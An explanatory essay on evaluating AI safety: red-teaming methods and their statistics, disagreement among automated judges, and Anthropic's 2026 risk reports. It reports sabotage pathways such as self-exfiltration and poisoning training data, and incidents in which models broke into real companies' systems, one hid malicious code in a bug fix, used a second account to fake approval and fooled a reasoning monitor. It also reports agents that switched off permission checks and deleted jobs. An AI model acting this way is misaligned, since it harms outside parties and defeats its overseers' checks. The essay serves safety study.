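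In April 2026 Anthropic's audit gave Claude Opus 4.7 about the same sycophancy score as its predecessors, but Anthropic's expert testers reported "sycophantic agreement under pushback", according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). As with GPT-4o, people noticed a problem that the scores did not reflect, but this time they could name it, and Anthropic published what they found.

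Reducing sycophancy can also increase other faults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in the previous Sonnet model but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic caught this because it was measuring both. The *System Card* also reports that Sonnet 5 can largely tell tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on its behaviour, but if a model were more candid in tests than with real users, these scores would be misleading.

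OpenAI's published tests have changed as well. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its report on the August 2026 update to ChatGPT, has no separate section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may still test for it internally. The report does include simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, in which the user's messages depend on the model's replies. In the self-harm conversations, 90% of replies from the new default model for paying users complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 97% for its predecessor. Trials with real users showed no increase in bad replies. OpenAI released the update and said it would investigate why the results differed.

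## Red teaming: what a search for failures can show

A fixed test can detect only the behaviour its designers chose to measure, which is why OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o did not detect its flattery. Red teaming is less restricted in principle, because a person or program trying to make a model fail can follow up anything odd. In practice, most exercises start from a list of harms, and other lists affect which failures the organisers report.

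### How an exercise runs

The organisers choose categories of harm and write instructions for the testers. The testers send messages to the model, and a person or another program judges whether each response is harmful. The usual result is a success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful response, so a low rate looks good for the model.

| Stage | What limits the search |
|---|---|
| Harm categories | Nobody looks for a harm outside the categories |
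| Instructions | Testers concentrate on the harms and examples mentioned |
| Attempts | Testers use only the languages, topics and lengths of conversation that occur to them |
| Judging | The judge has its own list of what counts as harm |
| Success rate | One number combines mild and severe failures, and does not show how many kinds there were |

The categories often come from somebody else's work. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of test prompts. Ten of them reused existing collections, along with the definitions of harm built into them. One interviewee considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy. This is a coverage argument, and the interviewees rarely asked whether such a taxonomy was complete.

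Even a long list can contain little variety. Another interviewee had used a list of more than 100 harmful actions and found that most entries were the same action reworded. Nineteen of the 22 attempts were also limited to single exchanges, although some failures appear only in longer conversations.

Automated testers can also run out of new kinds of prompt. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 20-hour run in which the standard methods found failures quickly and then levelled off, apparently for this reason. A Good-Turing estimate from such a run would be reassuringly low, but it would cover only the failures that those kinds of prompt could trigger.

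### How instructions change the results

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found 13 ways in which the instructions or the arrangements around them varied. Some testers had half an hour and others two weeks. Testers in one exercise were told to "make the AI behave badly", while those in others were given a single area of risk divided into subcategories. Some instructions never explained what would count as harmful. Of the 26 human exercises classified by target, 21 looked for specific categories of harm and five were open-ended.

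The team then ran a simulation to measure how much the instructions matter. They took five real sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human testers. An AI model rewrote each set at three levels of detail to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to autonomy, which in the taxonomy they used includes the misuse of intellectual property. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making a particular poison.

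This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same AI tester followed each one, making 100 attempts against each of five target models. Another AI model judged the responses. After the team discarded unusable responses, 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts remained.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
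| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of detail in the instructions depended on the harm and the target model. For psychological harm, the narrowest instructions had the highest success rate, 22.7%, but for the other two harms they had the lowest. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attempts to elicit physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broadest instructions and 5.3% with the narrowest. GLM-5.2 has strong safeguards against giving poison recipes, and the broad instructions left the tester free to look for physical harms with weaker safeguards. The result therefore doesn't show that broad wording is better for finding poison recipes.

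The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence. The rewriting did not change which of the five original sets had examples, so the comparison is between a few documents that also differ in other ways. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that something else about the sets with definitions may have made them less effective.

They also compare the effect of the instructions with that of the target model. In their statistical model, a typical change of harm category multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target multiplied them by about 1.31. They conclude that what an exercise looks for matters nearly as much as which model it tests. That holds for the five targets in the main experiment, all of which have freely available weights. When they added a much better defended commercial model, a typical change of target multiplied the odds by about 5.7. The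 instructions still had an effect, but it was far smaller than that of the target. Against the commercial model alone, the length of the instructions made no clear difference.

All these figures measure how often attempts succeeded, not how many different failures the tester found. The evidence on the variety of failures is a handful of examples. With the same target and the same kind of psychological harm, Gray Swan's instructions led to an attempt about finding distressed members of an online forum, and Anthropic's led to one about a therapist's reply to a distressed client. A tester who explored only one of these settings could easily miss a failure in the other. But because the team chose them by hand, the examples can't show how often the wording of instructions changes which failures a tester finds.

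No people took part in the simulation either. The experiments with pruned fault trees suggest that human testers would also neglect what their instructions leave out, but this would need a direct test.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery". An exercise may find few privacy failures, for instance, because its instructions hardly mentioned privacy. They recommend publishing the instructions with the results or, if that would help attackers, at least describing their length, scope, examples and definitions.

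### What finding nothing can prove

Red teaming can prove that a model is able to produce a harmful response, since one confirmed example is enough, but no number of harmless responses can rule out the possibility. A search that finds nothing is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found a failure if one existed.

By Bayes's theorem, a clean result, meaning that the search finds no failure, multiplies the odds that a failure exists by 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability that the search finds a failure if one exists. This is because a clean result has probability 1 − *q* if a failure exists and, assuming no false alarms, probability 1 if none does. If the odds were even beforehand, a clean result lowers the probability that a failure exists from 50% to 9% when *q* is 90%, but only to 47% when *q* is 10%.

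*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to eight widely used sets of test prompts. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, and the largest set in the comparison has 2,100 questions. The next table gives the chance that a model produces no harmful responses, for several true rates of harm and test sizes.

| True rate of harmful responses | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
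|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 37% |

If a model passes AdvBench without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that it responds harmfully to fewer than about 1 in 174 such prompts. But a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass 95% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence against a failure rate that low. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would need about 30,000 prompts, or about 300,000 for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

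Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. It concludes that for the rarest harms, which may include the most catastrophic, developers should stop building larger tests and rely on other kinds of evidence. That limit depends on an assumed budget, and cheaper testing would raise it. The rates of real catastrophic failures are also unknown, so nobody can say which are too rare to test for in this way.

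The paper is partly a defence of testing against critics who consider it nearly worthless. Kaur shows that for common harms, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a clean run of AdvBench is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. A run with exactly one failure also favours the safer model, by a factor of about seven, because the riskier one would fail about five times on average. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run favours the safer model by a factor of only 1.3, and one failure favours the riskier model by about 1.5.

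This comparison is about how often a model fails. One confirmed failure is still enough to show that the model can produce a particular output, such as working instructions for a weapon.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but many are variations on a few templates. If prompts came in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between responses in the same family, AdvBench's 520 prompts would give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The prompts may also differ from what the model will face after release. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real messages. Some difference is intended, since these tests imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. A better comparison would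 use real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

A skilled search can provide much more evidence than a long list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against the safe model as against the unsafe one (0.9 divided by 0.1). A fixed test for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide evidence this strong. If the same team would also break 85% of acceptably safe models, its failure would favour safety by a factor of only 1.5, so a high success rate alone does not show that a test is good.

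Developers can test how good a search is by trying it on a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, an outsider can't tell how much a clean result shows. The figure could also overstate how well the search works on other models, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than the one used for comparison. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, they count as a single trial.

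Published reports seldom contain the basic counts. In nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. It was in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, where four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would see one.

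### Comparing success rates

Developers often compare attack success rates to argue that a new model is safer than an old one or a competitor's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many such comparisons are unsound. For a comparison to be sound, the two rates have to estimate comparable quantities, and each has to be reasonably accurate.

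Success rates can differ because researchers count successes differently. In one published comparison of two testing methods, the newer had a success rate of 89% and the older 31%. The researchers collected 392 responses to each request with the newer method, and counted a success if the response that looked most harmful was actually harmful. They collected only one response to each request with the older method. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The newer method may still be better, but these figures don't show that it is.

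Some apparent failures result from badly chosen prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large study and found that many were innocuous, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about prohibited political activities, only one asked for something that would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy. A model that answered the other nine would have looked unsafe even though its answers would not clearly have broken the policy.

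The judge can also distort the comparison. The rate it reports is, on average,

(share of harmful responses it catches) × (true rate) + (share of harmless responses it wrongly flags) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose half of each of two models' responses are harmful. On the first model's responses, the judge catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. On the second's, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time for each model, but it reports that 60% of the first model's responses are harmful and 46% of the second's.

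For rare harms, false alarms can outnumber real failures. If 1 in 1,000 responses is harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones, the reported rate is about 11 in 1,000. About 11 of every 12 flagged responses are then harmless, so someone has to check a flagged response before it can count as a failure.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much automated judges disagree. They gave eight judges the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models, and one of the researchers labelled them by hand. The judges all agreed on 928 responses, most of them plainly harmless. But they split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the researcher considered harmful. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was safer.

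| Judge | Llama 2 success rate | Llama 3 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful responses, and 14 of the 16 were misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's tool had no category for misinformation, so it also missed many responses of this kind. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the researcher considered harmless, and nearly all of these were refusals, often of requests about bombs or weapons. The labels are one person's judgment, and the difference in HarmBench's figures could be due to chance. But a tool without a category for misinformation will tend to miss it, however well the testers search.

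The people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed found these judgments hard too. Some were unsure whether to count a response that went along with a dangerous request but gave useless instructions. Wan and colleagues found that few researchers explain how they decide. Of 76 papers on red teaming, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. The rest mostly took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge.

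*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) presents a system that runs about 7,000 harmful prompts from 16 datasets and treats the resulting success rates as comparable across models. Using the same prompts, number of tries and judge removes several sources of error, but one judge can still make different mistakes on different models, as in the 60% and 46% example. Checking a sample of each model's responses by hand would show how serious this problem was.

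### Fixed categories and open-ended search

Testing category by category works well for failures that a developer already knows to look for. It keeps testers from spending all their time on the easiest or most interesting harm, and the developer can repeat the test after a fix to see whether the failure has become rarer. Labelled failures are also easier to audit. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) makes this case for a taxonomy of failures in AI agents, which act through software tools, but acknowledges that the taxonomy may need updating as agents change.

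Open-ended search is better for finding harms that nobody has listed, but its results are harder to summarise because testers follow whatever looks promising and somebody has to sort the failures afterwards. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had fixed 22 categories before testing began. Another had collected real attempts to misuse a chatbot and then grouped them into six types. The fixed categories suited a systematic assessment but could miss surprises. Grouping the attempts afterwards could capture those, though the result depended more on the researcher's judgment.

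The two approaches work well in sequence. Open-ended testers find a new kind of failure, the developer adds it to the list, and category testing with new prompts then measures how common it is.

### Discovery and certification

Defenders of red teaming often value it for the failures it finds and do not claim that it certifies a model as safe. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use from their criticism, describing such exercises as a kind of "existence proof" that can reveal problems nobody had anticipated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls the methods "empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities". An example of a real failure is useful even if nobody can calculate a failure rate, because a developer can fix it before users encounter it without knowing how many others remain.

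In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) think that AI developers have made red teaming too narrow. The name comes from war games that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American military and intelligence agencies later used red teams to challenge the assumptions behind their own plans. Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to do the same from the start of a project, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, who might misuse the system and what it must never do. Such a team can question the list of harms itself, while testers given a finished model and a set of categories have little chance to do so.

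They also want red teams to examine the whole system, including the people who use it. This bears on the combination premise, because a model can pass every test alone and still fail when it works with other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that risks can emerge from such interactions even when safeguards work against narrowly defined harms. Majumdar and colleagues also advise developers to check that each fix has not created a new problem.

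Companies and regulators still have to decide whether to release a model, and they cannot determine from a list of repaired failures how many remain. Google DeepMind faced this problem when it argued in a safety case that a model lacked the abilities it would need for scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the company relied almost entirely on tests of the model's behaviour and never argued that such tests were enough to show that a danger was absent. The reviewers point out that in older safety engineering, such a claim would also draw on formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment.

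*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) proposes a more limited certificate for systems in which several AI agents interact. Developers would run the tests in the setting where they plan to use the system, and approve its operating rules only if the rates of specified failures stayed below limits set in advance. They would have to retest after any change to the model, its instructions, its resources or the rules. Such a certificate could be well founded for failures common enough to measure, but it would cover only the specified failures.

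## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports: eight listed pathways and a term for the rest

A certificate for specified failures doesn't show how much risk comes from all the others. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle dangerous AI capabilities. Version 2, from October 2024, committed Anthropic to arguing for the completeness premise by making a compelling case that no threat model it had left unevaluated carried a substantial amount of risk. A threat model is an account of who or what could cause harm, and how.

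Version 3 replaced that policy in February 2026, and Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports. In the first, the *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the company writes that it focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The second, in August, does include an argument that its list of dangers is good enough. Two weeks before publishing it, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests.

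### Four risks and eight pathways

The February report covers four categories of risk.

| Category | Danger | February rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | An AI model misuses its access inside an organisation and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | AI speeds up technology enough to upset the balance of power, or pursues dangerous goals while doing the research | Very low |
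| Existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources obtain them | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It includes sabotage because a model could make such a catastrophe much more likely without causing it directly. Its example of a large enough effect is a proportional increase of 50% or more, which would raise a 2% risk to at least 3%.

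For sabotage, Anthropic assesses eight pathways one by one:

- holding back effort across many safety research tasks
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
- planting hidden weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models
- poisoning future models' training data
- copying itself out of the company and operating independently
- running secretly inside the company's own systems
- sabotaging research at other leading AI developers
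- manipulating decisions in major governments.

A section of about a page on other pathways follows.

The list grew out of an October 2025 pilot report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, describes the work in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). The work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine "representative" pathways to catastrophic harm. Anthropic concluded that general evidence about the model's goals and abilities was reassuring about most of the salient pathways but not enough by itself.

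Unlike a complete list, a representative one requires an inference from the listed items to the rest. Pollsters can make this inference about a whole country from a thousand people chosen at random. Nobody can sample pathways at random, because there is no complete list of the ways an AI model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic chose the pathways it considered important, which are also the ones it was most likely to have prepared for.

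### How the August report divides the harm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is much more formal. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, and its section on misalignment concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, called Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally.

Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. It must also be able to influence what the model does. Anthropic then divides the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations into three parts:

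total harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through unlisted pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

The first two parts cover misalignment that arises by accident during training. The third covers misalignment that a person or another AI system creates on purpose, for example by tampering with training data.

Anthropic divides the first part again, according to whether it already knows about the misalignment and whether unknown misalignment would appear in many situations or only in a few. It calculates each piece as

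probability of the misalignment × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

If the probability were 10%, the expected harm 100 units and the unprevented share 20%, the result would be 2 units. Anthropic does not put numbers on these factors and argues for rating them in words. The table summarises its claims, and the first three rows refer to the eight pathways.

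| Source of harm | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent it |
| Unknown misalignment in many situations | Very unlikely, and safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent the harm |
| Unknown misalignment in a few situations | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent it |
| Unlisted pathways | "Threat modeling is sufficient" |
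| Deliberately engineered misalignment | Risk is low |

Several of these claims depend on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. The absence of alarming evidence is much less reassuring if the models have this ability.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the division into parts an "accounting identity". It is true whatever the size of each part, just as the formula for an incomplete list is true whatever the probabilities. Its advantage is that the sum includes unlisted pathways, along with a claim about them that critics can dispute. Many hazard-by-hazard safety cases make the same assumption about unlisted hazards without arguing for it.

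Writing out the sum also reveals a possible inconsistency in Anthropic's ratings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. But Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic rates one part of the total, engineered misalignment, as "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating could not be "very low" if the terms mean the same thing in both places. He does not think Anthropic has strictly defined them.

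Raising the rating was still reasonable. A formal argument can be mistaken, and unexpected events are a reason to trust it less even when they contradict none of its steps.

### Is the threat modelling sufficient?

Anthropic spends about two pages on the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, compared with nine on covert capabilities. It argues that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of, and that each is either unlikely or would probably be stopped in time. A separate section on limitations has four headings, none of which is about a missing pathway.

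This argument has some merit. A model could cause harm on the scale Anthropic is considering in only a few ways, and each would require access to something powerful. The eight pathways cover most of what a model working at an AI company could plausibly exploit: safety research, the next generation of models, its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the company's computers, and influence over other powerful organisations. Several pathways are also broad. For example, "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" covers a model that copies itself out of the company by any method and for any purpose.

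Some of the evidence also applies to pathways that are not on the list. A model that cannot hide its plans would have trouble hiding a plan that follows an unlisted pathway. Anthropic's monitors check for deception, sabotage and attempts to avoid observation as well as for steps along the eight pathways, so they might also detect steps along an unlisted one.

Mowshowitz accepts that the list is useful and necessary but denies that it is sufficient. He compares the problem to testing a machine-learning model. Developers test a model on examples kept out of its training, because good results on the training examples may show only that the model has learned those examples. Similarly, he argues, showing that the company can handle eight dangers it has prepared for is little evidence that it can handle one it has not considered. The eight would be much stronger evidence if they were a "held out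 test set", meaning that nobody had them in mind when designing the safeguards.

Anthropic could run a test of this kind by asking outsiders who had not seen the list to invent catastrophic scenarios, then checking whether its existing safeguards would stop them. If the safeguards stopped 20 out of 20 independent scenarios, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of scenarios from the same source would succeed. This result would depend on how inventive the outsiders were and would fall well short of proving the risk very low, but it would be evidence about pathways that nobody at Anthropic had listed.

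Mowshowitz also objects to what the threat model excludes. In February, Anthropic's definition of sabotage included harm that a model causes inadvertently, including through "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. The August version excludes sloppy code and "honest mistakes". He repeats an example from Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, in which an AI is careless about how it trains a new model or sets up other agents. This carelessness could produce a misaligned AI, even though the first AI is not misaligned by Anthropic's definition.

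A milder incident had already happened at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. None of the agents was under automated monitoring, and staff learned of the deletions only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If Anthropic is right, the deletion was an honest mistake of the kind the threat model excludes.

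Excluding mistakes keeps the analysis manageable, and most mistakes are far from catastrophic. But the exclusion makes the term for unlisted pathways smaller only by definition. A catastrophe that began with a careless agent would be just as bad, and the sum leaves out that risk.

### Models that attacked real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents found in 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic identified a fourth incident in August.

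All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
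| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth by September |

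A separate incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, according to the security blog's commentary, the model tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for a public software project, and used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

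The two sets of results show how much a failure rate depends on the test. In Anthropic's first search, six runs out of 141,006 led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. In the institute's test, about one in five Mythos 5 runs went beyond its limits. The institute ran a single challenge with an open internet connection and counted a wider range of actions. Many of Anthropic's runs may never have had a working connection, so the lower figure is not a good estimate of how often a connected model would misbehave.

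Anthropic's first search also missed some transcripts, including those of the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Under the capture-recapture method, complete agreement between two independent searches suggests that nothing is missing. These searches were not independent, because both relied on AI to judge what had happened and could have missed the same break-in.

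### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents twice in six weeks. On 30 July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). The models had been given false information and had, arguably reasonably, treated it as true. Anthropic noted that its newest model had stopped when it identified the target as real, and found this cautiously encouraging.

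By 31 August, Anthropic was attributing the incidents to both poor operational security and misalignment (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On 9 September it published a fuller assessment that identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

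The change came from experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and edited the evidence in front of them. Given clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its behaviour did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the rest of the transcript, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the incident.

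The July explanation looked weaker for the newest model as well. When researchers reran the incident from various points, the internal research model usually continued its attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 responded better to a different kind of evidence, attacking much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the result may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

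Anthropic had not anticipated any of this in its tests before release. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.

### Which pathway were they on?

None of the eight pathways describes these incidents well. The models attacked outside companies that happened to be reachable, while Anthropic's threat model concerns a model that misuses its position within an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. The models did not copy themselves elsewhere, set up a hidden deployment or interfere with safety research. The August report also gives offensive cyber capability no separate chapter or rating, although cyber incidents were the main reason for the higher misalignment rating.

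This does not refute the claim about threat modelling, which is only about catastrophic harm, and a list of pathways to global catastrophe can leave out incidents of this scale without being mistaken. The break-ins were serious for the companies involved, but the malicious package was available for about an hour and the models used mostly basic techniques. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models in its four incidents had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other models or tried to conceal what it had done. It also concluded that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

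The incidents are better understood as near misses. A model worked for many hours against real systems and explained away the evidence that they were real, and in some cases nobody noticed for months. With a more capable model and a more important target, the same behaviour could do much more damage. If a reckless model ever caused a catastrophe while pursuing a narrow task, the events might resemble these incidents more than any pathway on the list.

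The incidents also bear on the first row of Anthropic's table, known misalignment. The company had already described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness. In a business simulation, for example, one model had called price fixing unethical and then made excuses for doing it. Anthropic knew of these faults but had underestimated the harm they could do. It wrote in September that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. A longer list of pathways would not have corrected that estimate unless somebody had connected the fault to the new setting.

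The incidents also raise doubts about mitigation. For reversible harms, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would make many attempts, that many of these would happen where the company was monitoring, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one would be 52% after seven attempts and more than 99% after 50. But the four incidents involved seven runs, and Anthropic noticed none of them until it searched for them.

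The incidents don't test the argument directly, because they took place in an outside partner's test environment and the argument concerns Anthropic's internal use of its models. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its earlier security work missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". But the incidents show why independence matters. Anthropic found that one new monitor, which read the models' reasoning, would not have caught Mythos 5, because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. A monitor that makes this mistake once may make it every time, in which case further attempts add little to the chance of detection. Other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

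Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic would notice misalignment, given 141,006 runs with unintended internet access. The figure counts runs in which Claude *could* have had access, so he overstates it. His question is still fair, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for such runs.

### Listed risks and outside reviews

The August report also corrects an error about a danger already on the list. From May 2025 to April 2026, automated filters against biological misuse blocked nothing in the traffic from outside workers who rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people took part, in roughly 133 million exchanges, according to the security blog's commentary. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged.

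Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. It also argued that help with a biological weapon would take weeks of sustained work, so harm from a few exchanges was unlikely. But it raised its February rating for existing kinds of weapons from "very low" to "low". In February it had listed real-time filters among its protections without knowing about the gap, much as the Nimrod's safety case had listed a fire suppression system the aircraft did not have. Even a complete list of pathways would not have helped, because the item premise was false.

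Outside reviewers have found other weaknesses. Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk from automated research was very low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk could still have been very low even if the argument was inadequate.

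In November, METR returned to the subject in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. Anthropic believed that AI was speeding up its research by less than that. The disagreement matters because the company's policy links the threshold to stronger safeguards.

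How much a review can establish depends on what the reviewers can see. For the November review, METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its review. Reviewers who see only the report can test its reasoning, but they cannot check whether a filter it describes is switched on.

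In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the break-ins, initially lasting eight weeks. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees are allowed to share confidential information with its investigators. The investigators could therefore find things Anthropic did not know to report.

### Where an AI safety case should start

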